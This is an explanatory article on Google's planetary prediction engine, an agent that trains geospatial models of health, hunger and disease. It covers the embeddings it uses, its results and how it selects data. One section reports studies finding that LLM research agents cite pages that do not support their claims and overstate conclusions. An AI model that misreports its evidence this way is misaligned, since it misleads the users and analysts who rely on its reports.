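# Google's planetary prediction engine

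## What did Google announce?

The planetary prediction engine is an experimental AI system from Google that builds predictive models of places. A user describes in ordinary language some quantity that differs from place to place, such as the rate of diabetes or the share of households short of food. The engine looks for data that might help to predict that quantity, trains a model on them, tests the model and writes a report. Google Research, the company's research division, made the system public on 27 August 2026, when Pasumarthi and Shetty (2026), in *Planetary prediction engine*, introduced it as the newest part of Earth AI, Google's family of models, datasets and agents for questions about the Earth's surface and the people on it. (An agent, in this sense, is a program in which a large language model plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools.)

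Google's researchers wrote the accompanying technical paper with co-authors at the Institut National de Recherche Biomédicale (INRB), the national biomedical institute of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and at the University of Oxford. The UN World Food Programme supplied survey data on hunger in Nigeria.

Requests to the engine can be very short. In one test, the researchers only asked it to model US health indicators, predict the percentage of people with high cholesterol, and give the accuracy score. Their request about the 2026 Ebola outbreak was more technical. They specified the dates that separated training data from test data and how to score the forecasts. Users will often also provide some known values, such as survey results from the districts that surveyors managed to reach, and the engine uses these to work out which areas and dates it needs data for. It then returns a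 set of predictions and a written report.

An off-the-shelf language model directs the whole process of selecting data, merging them with Google's own numerical summaries of places, and then training and checking models.

Pasumarthi and Shetty call the engine an early-stage research project. Google's Earth AI site lists an experimental capability that trains custom predictive models from simple prompts and the user's own data. The description fits the engine but does not name it.

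### The work behind a map

An aid agency might want a map of hunger by district when surveyors have visited only some of the districts. Its analysts have to estimate the rest from things they can measure everywhere. Rainfall comes from satellites as a grid of squares. Food prices come from individual markets. Population figures come from a census, which may use older district boundaries than the survey. Before modelling, the analysts have to find these sources, check that they cover the right months, and combine them into a table with one row per district. They must then decide how to handle missing entries, choose a type of model, and check that it works on districts that were not used to train it.

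Pasumarthi and Shetty say that this manual work takes weeks and that the engine cuts it to minutes. They argue that the delay does the most harm in a humanitarian crisis, when people need the map quickly. Software known as AutoML has been able to try out many models automatically for years, and newer agents do something similar using a language model. But according to Pasumarthi and Shetty, these tools start from a finished table, which somebody still has to make. The engine is supposed to take over that step.

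### How to read the scores

Nearly all of Google's evidence for the engine is accuracy scores, so the invented example below shows how to calculate one by hand.

Suppose surveyors have measured the percentage of households short of food in 50 districts. That percentage is the target, the quantity a model has to predict. Rainfall, the price of maize and the distance to a paved road are covariates, the named, measured inputs. The analysts train the model on 45 districts, the training set, and hide the percentages for the other five, the test set. They do this because a flexible model can memorise the districts it has seen and still be useless elsewhere.

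They also need something to compare the model with. This is the baseline, the existing or simpler method, and here it is a model that uses rainfall alone. The results for the five hidden districts might look like this, in per cent of households:

| District | Survey result | Baseline's prediction | New model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 35 |
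| D | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| E | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 600 | 250 |

The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of variation in the target that a model accounts for. To get it, start with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average for every district. The average here is 30, the five districts miss it by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the squares of those misses add up to 1,000. The new model misses by 10, 0, 5, 5 and 10, and its squared errors add up to 250. Then

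R² = 1 − (squared error ÷ squared variation around the mean) = 1 − 250/1,000 = 75%.

The baseline scores 1 − 600/1,000 = 40%, so the new model scores 35 percentage points higher. A perfect model would score 100%, one no better than guessing the average would score 0%, and a worse one would score below zero.

The new model predicts only district B exactly, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about seven points, so an R² of 75% does not mean that it got three quarters of the districts right. The score also depends on how much the true values differ between districts. If the five true values had been 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34, errors of the same size would have given an R² of −525%, because there would have been so little variation to account for. This is one reason to be careful when comparing a score for diabetes with a score for floods.

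To learn which inputs improve the predictions, the analysts can run an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They might remove the distance to a paved road, train the model again, and find that R² falls from 75% to 70%. Road distance then adds five points to what rainfall and prices already provide. This figure can understate how much roads matter. If maize is also expensive in remote districts, either covariate can substitute for the other, so removing only one will lower R² very little.

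The 75% depends on which five districts the analysts hid. A confidence interval puts a range around the score to allow for this. Analysts often calculate it with the bootstrap, which means drawing five districts at random from the same five, with repeats allowed, and working out R² again. Drawing B three times and D twice gives 90%, while drawing A twice, B twice and C once gives 20%. After a few thousand draws, the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. With five districts this range is too wide to be useful, but with thousands of places it can be as narrow as one or two percentage points.

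### Three kinds of task

The researchers tried the engine on three kinds of problem, and one recipe underlies them all. Write X for the facts about a place, y for the target, and f for a model with adjustable settings θ. Training means choosing the θ that makes the total penalty

Σ L(f(X; θ), y)

as small as possible over the places where y is available, where L is a penalty that grows with the error. The trained model then receives X for places where nobody knows y. What changes from one kind of task to another is which places, and which dates, supply the answers.

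The simplest task is filling gaps at one scale, which the researchers call spatial regression. The model learns from surveyed districts and predicts values for the rest, as in the invented example. The US tests on health and natural hazards are spatial regression tasks.

Downscaling is used when survey results exist only for large areas, such as states, and the user wants figures for the smaller areas inside them. The model is trained on the state results, then estimates the figure for each small area from data such as its rainfall and prices. Because the training data includes no small-area results, the accuracy of these estimates depends on whether patterns that hold between states also hold within them, which is not guaranteed.

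Nowcasting means estimating the present or very near future of something whose reports arrive late. For epidemics, the researchers predict how much a place's total of confirmed cases will grow over the next seven days. They train the model on examples from many places and many earlier weeks so that it can learn how the disease has been moving.

### From answering questions to training models

Google had been developing the components for nearly two years. In November 2024 it introduced the Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM), which condenses information about people and their activity in a place into a list of numbers. In April 2025, *Geospatial Reasoning* (Schottlander and Shekel, 2025) presented a research effort to use Google's language model Gemini to coordinate several such models. Its example was a crisis manager who, after a hurricane, could ask what fraction of buildings in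 each neighbourhood were damaged and where to send relief first.

On 30 July 2025, *Google Earth AI* (Phillips and Matias, 2025) introduced the name Earth AI for a collection of models and datasets covering weather, floods, wildfires, satellite imagery and population. Some of these already supplied the flood and fire alerts in Google's Search and Maps. The same day, Google added AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that does for the land surface roughly what PDFM does for people.

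On 23 October 2025, Google announced an agent that works across the collection. *Google Earth AI* (Efron and Barrington, 2025) describes how the agent breaks a complicated question into steps and calls on a different model or database for each. *New updates and more access to Google Earth AI* (Matias and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that combines flood forecasts with population density to decide who needs cash aid. The technical account, *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025), includes a test of 100 fill-in-the-blank questions, such as which US county of at least 3,000 people had the most PhDs per head in 2022. The agent scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, maps and coding tools.

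That agent mostly answered questions, but it could already train a model when a question called for one. Efron and Barrington describe a request to find the people most at risk from an approaching storm. The agent takes the forecast of hurricane-force winds, looks up the populous counties in the path, and fetches and overlays their boundaries. It then trains a small model on the spot, using PDFM's numbers and county statistics, to identify the most vulnerable postal codes. Finally, it searches satellite images of one of those postal codes for critical infrastructure. Bell and colleagues list this kind of training among the agent's standard tools, and say it uses the ready-made summaries from Google's core models.

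The engine's novelty is narrower than the phrase "training models from a prompt" suggests. It makes model training, which had been one step in a longer answer, its whole task. It also looks for covariates that suit the particular target, using the open web if the established databases lack them, screens what it finds, and searches across several model families.

The October 2025 work also supplies two of the baselines for the engine. Bell and colleagues had combined PDFM with AlphaEarth by hand to predict 21 US health indicators and 20 natural-hazard scores, and reached an average R² of 0.60 on each set. Google's researchers are referring to these models when they compare the engine with a "manual expert pipeline".

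Google has continued to work on the question-answering agent alongside the engine. Google Research published a post about geospatial agents on 14 October 2026, seven weeks after the engine's debut. Its *Google Earth AI* page also lists a 2026 evaluation of the agent on analytical problems from geospatial practitioners.

### The headline results

Pasumarthi and Shetty report five main comparisons. The health indicators come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the hazard scores come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Social Vulnerability Index is a CDC measure based on poverty, household make-up, minority status, housing and transport. The Ebola comparison uses Recall@10, the share of newly infected health zones that were among the ten ranked most at risk.

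| Kind of task | What the engine predicted | Score | Baseline | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | 21 CDC health indicators, US | Mean R² | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| Filling gaps | 20 FEMA natural-hazard scores, US | Mean R² | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| Filling gaps | Social Vulnerability Index, US | Mean R² | 58.6% | 66.2% |
| Downscaling | Food insecurity in Nigeria, from states to local government areas | R² | 31.5% | 66.1% |
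| Nowcasting | Health zones newly infected with Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Recall@10 | about 73% | 83.3% |

The Ebola figure represents 15 of 18 newly infected zones over five weekly forecasts, and its baseline is a published statistical model of the same outbreak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 76.1% to 77.6% for the average over the health indicators, but from 55.9% to 72.8% for Nigeria, where the researchers had 30 states to resample.

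## What does the engine already know about places?

Long before anyone makes a request, Google condenses many facts about each place into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings come from two models, PDFM for people and AlphaEarth for the land. The engine adds them to the covariates it gathers for a particular target. It looks up a district's embeddings much as it would look up the district's rainfall, without retraining either model.

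A neural network can make an embedding by compression. It takes in hundreds or thousands of measurements of a place, passes them through a layer that holds far fewer numbers, and rebuilds the original measurements from that layer alone. Training reduces the rebuilding error, and the numbers in the narrow layer are the embedding. Compression works because measurements overlap. If towns with many tractor dealers usually have few sushi restaurants, the network can save space by storing something that predicts both counts. Nobody chooses what each number means, and the numbers generally have no plain-language names, but places with similar measurements get similar lists of numbers. This training needs no survey results, so the network can also learn from districts that no surveyor has visited.

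### PDFM: people and their activity

Agarwal, Sun and colleagues built the original PDFM for the contiguous United States and described it in *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024). They listed up to 500 of the most popular Google searches in each postal code from July 2022, excluding any made fewer than 20 times. From the over a million different searches on these lists, they kept the 1,000 that appeared in the most postal codes and recorded how often each one occurred in each place. They also used Google Maps to count places in 1,192 categories, such as health care facilities, and measure how busy each category was over a month. Finally, they added weather and air-quality readings.

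A graph neural network combines these signals. It treats every postal code and county as a point, linked to areas of the same type whose centres lie within 100 miles. It also links postal codes to the counties they overlap, and places to others with similar search habits. The model mixes each place's data with data from a sample of its neighbours, which helps where a place's own data are patchy, and compresses the result into 330 numbers. It is trained to reconstruct the search data from the first 128 numbers, the maps and busyness data from the next 128, and the weather and air quality data from the last 74.

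Agarwal and colleagues tested the embeddings on 27 targets: 21 health indicators, plus income, home value, night-time lights, population density, tree cover and elevation. To test gap-filling, they hid all the postal codes in a fifth of counties. For extrapolation they hid a fifth of the states, so that the model had no known values nearby. For downscaling they trained on county figures and predicted the postal codes, scoring the predictions by their correlation with the true values inside each county (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship). The comparisons included a plain average of known values that gives nearer places more weight, and GeoCLIP, a set of embeddings learned from 4.72 million Flickr photographs. These are the averages for the health indicators:

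| Test | Score | Distance-weighted average | GeoCLIP | PDFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | R² | 37% | 46% | 73% |
| Extrapolation to hidden states | R² | −13% | 33% | 58% |
| Downscaling to postal codes | Correlation within counties | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

PDFM leads by a wide margin in all three tests, but a correlation of 0.46 leaves about four fifths of the variation inside a county unexplained. Other methods also did better on a few physical geography tasks. GeoCLIP was better at extrapolating tree cover, and the distance-weighted average was better at downscaling elevation.

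The paper's headline score for gap-filling, an R² of 83% across all 27 tasks, is too generous. It matches an average that counts the 21 health indicators as a single task. Weighting every task equally gives about 76%. The health figures are estimates from a CDC statistical model that uses census data, so a high score on them means agreement with another model, not with a count of patients.

Google has since extended PDFM to 17 countries. When Bell and colleagues used it to fill gaps in elevation, night-time lights, population density and tree cover, R² averaged 85% across the countries, with a low of 63% in Nigeria. They also produced embeddings for each month over two years. Using the current month's embeddings instead of fixed ones from July 2023 reduced errors in estimating emergency visits for COVID-19, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus), with most of the improvement in autumn and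 winter.

*Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that processes each place independently, without the earlier links between neighbours. The technical paper *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) lists the engine's embeddings of 330 or 512 numbers for states, counties, US postal-code areas and cities.

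### AlphaEarth: the land surface

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns a series of satellite images of one spot into 64 numbers. The model uses optical images from Sentinel-2, optical and thermal images from Landsat 8 and 9, and images from Sentinel-1, whose radar works through cloud.

During training, the model also has to reproduce data it does not receive as input, including ground elevation, vegetation height measured by a laser on the International Space Station, monthly temperature and rainfall, and changes in stored water that satellites detect through tiny shifts in gravity. Training also links the model's 64 numbers for each location to Wikipedia articles about it and to records of species people have seen there. After training, the model needs only the satellite images to produce the numbers, but they carry some of this other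 information. Google has released the numbers for every year from 2017 to 2024, covering nearly all the world's land in squares 10 metres across.

A district of 1,000 square kilometres contains ten million of these squares, and the engine needs one list for the whole district. Bell and colleagues describe matching both sets of embeddings to the same administrative regions before training. The simplest way to do this with AlphaEarth is to average each of the 64 numbers over all the squares in a region. But a town that covers 1% of a district contributes only 1% of a plain average, even if most of the inhabitants live there. Weighting the squares by population would help when the target concerns people.

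Brown and colleagues ran 15 tests with public data on subjects such as crop types in Ethiopia, oil palm plantations and land cover in Europe. They kept the training sets small, with at most 300 labelled examples per category, where a label is a known value of the target for one place. AlphaEarth's errors were on average 23.9% smaller than those of the best alternative in each test. This advantage fell to 10.4% with ten examples per category and to 4.18% with one.

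The advantage also varied by subject. AlphaEarth reached an R² of 58% for evapotranspiration, the water that land and plants lose to the air, while no rival exceeded 20%. Its lead was much smaller for emissivity, a measure of how well a surface gives off radiation, where it reached 72% and the closest rival 69%. None of the 15 tests concerned health, income or hunger.

The two sets complement each other. In Bell and colleagues' work on US hazard scores, AlphaEarth alone did much better than PDFM on wildfire (77% against 54%), while PDFM did better on social vulnerability (44% against 30%).

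### How a regression uses the numbers

Turning an embedding into a prediction can take nothing more than multiplication and addition. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the numbers in a place's embedding. A linear regression predicts

ŷ = w₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₃₃₀e₃₃₀,

where training chooses the weights w. Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers and that training on surveyed districts had produced the weights 20, 30 and −10. A district with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would then get a prediction of 20 + 24 − 6 = 38% of households short of food, and one with (0.6, 0.8) would get 20 + 18 − 8 = 30%.

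The squares of the two numbers add up to 1 in both districts. The engine scales real embeddings the same way, so each list has a length of 1 when treated as an arrow in space. Ma and colleagues avoid rescaling the numbers separately because that would change the angles between the arrows, which carry information about how places relate.

Embeddings can help when labels are few. A model that started from the raw data would have to learn from the surveyed districts alone how thousands of searches, shops and weather readings go together. The network that made the embeddings has already learned those patterns from every place in its data, so a model that uses the embeddings only has to learn from the surveyed districts how the patterns relate to hunger.

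They still have to set a lot of weights. With 330 of them and only 30 labelled states, endlessly many combinations fit the training data perfectly, and most would predict badly elsewhere. A common remedy is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that make

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

as small as possible. The second term penalises large weights, and a bigger λ makes the penalty stronger. Agarwal and colleagues found that this simple method worked fairly well with PDFM. More complex models improved on it for filling gaps and extrapolating, but not for downscaling, where they had only about a tenth as many labels.

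### Tests beyond Google's benchmarks

Most of the tests above used data-rich countries or physical features of the land. In *Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data*, Metz, Haggard and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of predicting routine statistics from health facilities in Malawi. They divided the country into the facilities' 552 catchment areas and looked at 15 indicators, including HIV cases, child vaccinations and malnutrition. They compared PDFM, AlphaEarth and a third set of embeddings made from mobile phone records with two standard methods of estimating a value from nearby places. Google made a special PDFM set for the project with just 16 numbers per area. The test was not independent, because some of the authors came from Google and Google.org, its charitable arm, paid for the work.

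Some form of embedding beat the standard methods for 13 of the 15 indicators, though the standard methods were weak, with an average R² of about 9%. A model using all three sets scored 63% for population density, 57% for new HIV cases and 47% for child vaccinations in cross-validation, which hides each part of the training data in turn and tests the model on it.

Part of that success came from predicting where people live, since a more populous area has more cases of nearly everything. The combined model had an R² of 34% for the number of tuberculosis cases but only 4% for cases per head. Malnutrition was also close to unpredictable, perhaps because only 227 areas had usable data. Averaging nearby places worked better than any of the embeddings for predicting the share of HIV tests that showed treatment was not controlling the virus.

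The most independent test so far is by researchers at the Universities of Southampton and Liverpool, although Google supplied the embeddings and technical help. Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, estimated how the population of Brazil, Nigeria and the United States is distributed between small areas. They compared PDFM with 23 ordinary covariates, such as night-time lights, building density and distance to roads. They hid whole states or counties at a time and repeated each test 100 times with three types of model. Across all the comparisons, PDFM reduced the variation left unexplained by a median of 20.1%. These are the median R² scores for one type, the random forest, which averages many decision trees:

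| Country | 23 ordinary covariates | PDFM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Brazil | 28.7% | 43.0% |
| Nigeria | 13.2% | 18.8% |

PDFM did better than the other method everywhere, but both did poorly in Nigeria. The Nigerian values used as ground truth are also weak, because they were projected from a census by assuming that every local government area in a state grows at the same rate.

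Zhang and colleagues then ranked the ordinary covariates by usefulness and added them one at a time. With the three countries pooled, the best subset reached a median R² of 53.4%, slightly above the 50.4% for all of PDFM. Adding the weaker covariates lowered the score to 47.5%. The ranges overlapped considerably, and PDFM was still better at matching the overall distribution of people. But some of PDFM's advantage came from comparing it with an unpruned set of covariates. This matters for the engine because it selects covariates as well as using embeddings.

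The advantage also reversed with a change of scale. When Zhang and colleagues combined US postal-code data into counties and hid whole states, the ordinary covariates scored 75.4% and PDFM 65.8%. Building counts and night-time lights are still easy to interpret when added up or averaged over a larger area, but averaging embeddings can destroy some of the pattern in them. Google makes separate PDFM embeddings for counties, which should avoid this problem, but any method that averages AlphaEarth's squares over a district could run into it.

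### Five public-health studies

Muslim and colleagues, at Google and several partner institutions, report five studies of PDFM in public health. The studies are useful because they include failures and because several compare the embeddings with good existing data.

One study estimated deaths from heart disease in 3,091 US counties. Adding PDFM to a decision-tree model trained on records from 2013 to 2022 cut its average error for 2023 from 26.2 deaths per county to 18.7. Adding ten census measures instead, such as age and income, did about as well, at 19.1. PDFM's practical advantage is speed, since it needs one month of data, while the census figures for small counties pool five years of surveys. Neither source made much difference in a second type of model, which already accounted for patterns across space and time.

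A harder version of the task used only deaths from 2023 and hid a fifth of the counties. The better type of model had an average error of 48.4 deaths with no covariates, 45.0 with PDFM and 42.1 with the census measures. Using both gave an error of 47.8, worse than either alone. Muslim and colleagues think that 340 inputs were too many for a single year of data. Extra embeddings can therefore make predictions worse when labels are limited, which is when they are supposed to be most useful.

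PDFM made a more distinctive contribution near the Canadian border, where national statistics stop even though people's habits and media cross it. A model of measles vaccination in 146 US border counties had an R² of 15.9% when it used only US embeddings. Adding embeddings for nearby Canadian areas raised the R² to 21.6%. Across all US counties, adding them changed the R² by less than one percentage point.

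In the two outbreak studies, the benefit depended on how far ahead the forecast was. For dengue in about 2,450 Mexican municipalities, PDFM improved the average forecast one month ahead but did not reliably improve it at three or six months. Even at one month it helped in only 47.6% of municipalities, though the gains there were much larger than the losses elsewhere. The researchers used embeddings from October 2023 for the whole period from January 2020 to August 2025, so many of the forecasts had access to information from after the forecast date. Replacing these with embeddings from October 2025 barely changed the result, which suggests that the embeddings mostly capture lasting features of a municipality.

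PDFM embeddings did not reliably improve cholera forecasts based on recent case numbers one or two weeks ahead in 403 health zones of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but they did help at eight weeks. Of the five zones the model ranked most at risk each week, an average of 2.10 went on to have an outbreak, compared with 1.78 without the embeddings.

Muslim and colleagues suggest that embeddings help most with forecasts one to two months ahead, when recent case numbers are less useful and the next season is not yet the main influence. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't fit well with preliminary work on dengue in Brazil that Bell and colleagues report. In that work, adding PDFM to the forecasting model used in the Mexican study raised R² from 50% to 69% at six months and from 46% to 66% at twelve.

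PDFM failed most clearly when researchers used it to make predictions about individuals rather than places. They used survey data on 332,970 US mothers to predict symptoms of postpartum depression. Given one mother with symptoms and one without, the model without PDFM assigned the higher risk to the mother with symptoms 62% of the time. Adding PDFM raised this by 0.2 percentage points. That was only 15% of the improvement from adding the mother's income and whether she was on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The location data divided the country into just 87 areas, but even a finer embedding would give neighbours the same numbers.

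### Whom the signals miss

PDFM's search data come from Google users and represent some places much better than others. In the original US version, Agarwal and colleagues had no search data for areas with fewer than 1,000 people or smaller than three square kilometres. They also dropped postal codes where nearly all of the 1,000 searches were missing. The remaining 28,000 postal codes held over 95% of the US population.

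The gap is much wider in poorer countries. Only 19.7% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used the internet in 2024, according to figures that Muslim and colleagues cite. They had to combine six months of data to get enough searches for the cholera study, which makes the embeddings slow to reflect a sudden crisis. In Malawi, Metz and colleagues put internet use at 15%. About 60% of Malawians reported access to a mobile phone, so phone records cover more people, but they still leave out many of the poorest. Zhang and colleagues say digital signals may also represent children badly.

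The embeddings can still be useful in such places. PDFM also contains maps and weather, and AlphaEarth does not depend on people having phones. Zhang and colleagues found that PDFM tended to improve the estimated distribution of people more in less-developed areas, where lights and buildings are weaker indicators of where people are. But a district's embedding could reflect its connected residents while the outcome being predicted, such as hunger, is concentrated among the unconnected ones. A good average score across districts would not reveal that. In the postpartum study, a gap between groups persisted with or without PDFM. Under a rule meant to find 80% of cases, every model found fewer than half of those among Asian mothers.

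### Privacy and interpretability

Google protects privacy mainly by aggregating the data. The original PDFM contains totals for whole postal codes and counties, and each of the 1,000 searches occurred at least 14,000 times in the data. Agarwal and colleagues also removed the wording of the searches from their later analysis, and say that the dataset contained no personally identifiable information. The newer version groups searches into broader topics, which also helps in places with little data.

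These measures make it hard to trace a number back to a person, but they don't mathematically guarantee privacy. Agarwal and colleagues say that more sensitive data or smaller populations would require techniques such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the published result hardly depends on any one person.

Compression also makes the data hard to interpret. If a model relies on median income, an analyst can ask whether that makes sense and why income matters. With PDFM, the analyst can only tell which group of signals a number came from. For example, Agarwal and colleagues could show that the search numbers were the best single source for predicting chronic lung disease and the maps numbers the best for high cholesterol, but they could not tell which searches or shops were responsible. Muslim and colleagues accept that this makes embeddings less suitable for studying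 why health differs between places.

Embeddings also make it harder to check what information a model uses. Someone predicting diabetes might exclude insulin sales, because they result from the disease rather than cause it. Searches about insulin could put the same information into an embedding, and nobody could find it among the 330 numbers and remove it.

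## How does it find and choose data?

Google makes the embeddings in advance, but the engine has to find covariates for each new request. Suppose the aid agency from the invented example uploads a table of the districts it has surveyed and asks the engine to estimate the percentage of households short of food in all the others. The table gives each surveyed district's name, the month of the survey and that percentage. Nothing in it could predict hunger, and the agency hasn't suggested any data that might.

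A language model first identifies the type of task, because this affects the search. Ma and colleagues say the engine concentrates on demographic facts that change slowly when the task is to fill gaps. If the request concerns a disease spreading from place to place, the engine also estimates how much people travel between each pair of places and measures distances to points of interest.

Most of the example requests that Ma and colleagues published name the task, so it is hard to know how reliably the engine identifies it. The health request is for "a spatial regression model", and the Nigerian one is for "Super-Resolution downscaling". One exception is a request about social vulnerability. It is worded as a request for a spatial regression model, but the researchers class it as downscaling from US counties to postal-code areas.

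The data search then runs in six steps, starting with the agency's own table.

### Reading the user's table

From the labelled data, the engine takes the type of area, the format of the join key and the period covered. A join key is the column that identifies each place, so that software can match rows from different tables. Names often make poor keys. Nigeria has a local government area called Surulere in Lagos State and another in Oyo State, so matching by name alone could attach Lagos's food prices to the district in Oyo. Codes can also fail to match, because a spreadsheet may drop the first zero from a code such as 01001, the official code for Autauga County, Alabama. Ma and colleagues give no figures for how often the engine mismatches places.

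### Deciding what to look for

In the second step, the language model lists candidate covariates in what Ma and colleagues call a Signal Guide. The guide separates direct signals, the essential variables for the subject, from proxy signals, which stand in for them. For hunger, direct signals would include food prices, harvests and household income. Few countries measure household income by district every month, so the engine might use the brightness of lights at night instead. A proxy is supposed to have a well-established causal link to the variable it replaces, and the engine checks every signal in the guide against published research and official reports.

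Such a check can show that somebody has found the relationship somewhere, but not that it holds in these districts this year. For example, night lights may track income well between cities but badly between farming villages without electricity. Oil fields that burn off gas look bright whatever the neighbouring households earn.

Training provides some protection, since a covariate that predicts nothing in the surveyed districts should end up with little influence. But when there are only 30 labelled states, as in the Nigerian test, a useless covariate can match the target by chance. A proxy that works in the surveyed districts can also fail in the others, especially if fighting kept surveyors out of them.

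Language models also make mistakes when they cite sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the pages that 14 models cited when answering research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring was strict because the language model that judged the citations had to count uncertain cases as unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented.

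Newer models still overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) took the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems and searched each report's own sources for evidence for and against them. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, 85% to 93% of the conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence justified, depending on the set of questions. In the two best systems, OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6, the figure was between 23% and 32%. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A common overstatement was to present a result as general when researchers had found it only under narrow conditions. The same mistake could lead the engine to use a proxy everywhere because it works in one country.

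None of these tests involved the engine, and Ma and colleagues don't say which language model checks its signals. A bad citation should also harm the engine's predictions less than it would harm a research report, because the covariate still has to predict something. It would mostly harm the explanation. If the engine justifies using night lights by citing a paper that found no link between them and hunger, the agency could get an accurate map and still draw the wrong conclusion about why people are hungry.

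### Databases first, then the open web

The third step is to query established databases, and the engine chooses between three of them according to the type of signal.

Population, income, poverty and disease figures come from Data Commons, a Google project that combines over 100 public datasets, with 250 billion data points, from governments and other organisations. Its main function is to make the datasets compatible, so that a county in one can be matched to the same county in another. The collection includes the CDC's PLACES estimates, according to Data Commons' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The engine's 21 health targets also come from PLACES, so a search for covariates could return the same values the engine is meant to predict. The engine relies on a later filter, the Feature Gate, to reject them.

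Google Earth Engine supplies environmental data that start out as pixels, such as soil moisture or the greenness of vegetation. It holds over 80 petabytes of satellite images and scientific data, some more than 30 years old, and has tools to turn millions of pixels into one figure per district.

Google Maps Platform Insights supplies counts of points of interest, such as the number of grocery shops in an area. According to Google's *Places Insights overview*, the monthly records begin in January 2024, so an older survey has no matching counts. The overview also describes a query method that omits counts from 0 to 4 to protect privacy, which would make a district with four clinics look the same as one with none. Another method returns exact counts, including zeros. Ma and colleagues don't say which method the engine uses, though the difference could be large in poor rural districts.

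Earlier agents were limited to a list like this. *An Autonomous GIS Agent Framework for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one that chooses from a fixed set of sources, each with a handbook explaining how to download its data. Such an agent can't use a source until somebody has written its handbook. The engine's fourth step is meant to reach sources without one. If the databases lack a signal, the engine searches the web for files on government portals, the UN's humanitarian data exchange and academic archives such as Zenodo, then downloads them and checks them with code.

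The open web has more data than an index of documented datasets, but its data is harder to use. Chen, Alrashed and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* by giving two versions of an agent 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore". One version searched the ordinary web. The other searched an index of 90 million datasets whose publishers had described them in a standard format. About 60% of the results were highly relevant for both versions, but only 28.0% of the web results were also machine-readable and properly documented, compared with 46.4% of the index results. The web agent often returned an article about the data or the front page of a portal. However, it found something for 56 of the queries, while the index agent did so for only 40.

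The engine may do better than that web agent, which used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and returned search results without trying to download anything. Chen and colleagues recommend searching well-documented datasets first and the open web only if that fails, which is close to what the engine does.

Web sources also change. A ministry can replace a spreadsheet, correct it or take it down, so the same request may produce a different model a month later. Ma and colleagues set the language model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random but doesn't stop the sources from changing. For their own experiment, Chen and colleagues saved the content of each page at the time of the search. The engine's record of sources would help somebody trace a missing file, but repeating the analysis would require a saved copy.

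### What the ranking rewards

The engine now has a pile of datasets of very different quality. In the fifth step it scores each one on five dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Ma and colleagues set out the scheme as follows:

| Dimension | Weight | How a dataset earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and licence | 5 | 4 for openly licensed data from an established repository; 3 for open data from a government or NGO; 2 for academic data that require attribution; 0 for a restrictive or unknown licence |
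| Signal alignment | 3 | 4 for exactly the variable wanted; 3 if it needs transforming; 2 for a proxy; 0 if only loosely related |
| Fit in space and time | 2 | Covers the area and overlaps with the dates of the prediction |
| Format and quality | 1 | 4 for structured data that are ready to use; 2 for a standard format; 0 for an outdated or damaged file |
| Redundancy | 1 | Adds something that a higher-scoring source does not already provide |

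Suppose the engine is searching for district food prices. A traders' association has posted those prices on its website without mentioning a licence, while an established repository has openly licensed rainfall data, which could serve as a proxy. If the other scores are equal, the rainfall data score 4×5 + 2×3 = 26 points and the actual prices score 0×5 + 4×3 = 12. Even an openly licensed dataset loosely connected to food prices would score 20.

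The other three dimensions could hardly make up the gap. If each also runs from 0 to 4, they are worth 16 points in total, and the price data would have to lead by more than 14. The publisher also makes a large difference. The same prices would score 27 points and narrowly beat the rainfall data if they came from a government, but would score 22 and lose if they came from a university that requires attribution.

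The source of the data matters because an aid agency needs to know that it is allowed to publish a map, and its partners will ask where the numbers came from. Official sources usually explain how they collected their data, but there may be no way to tell whether an anonymous spreadsheet is reliable.

But it is odd to trade off licences against relevance. It would seem better to exclude any dataset whose licence forbids the agency's use, however relevant it is, and then rank the rest mainly by relevance and reliability, since a more open licence won't improve the predictions once use is permitted. The scheme also gives the same zero to a file whose owner prohibits reuse and to one whose owner never thought about licensing, though the latter may be the only local source in a country with few official statistics.

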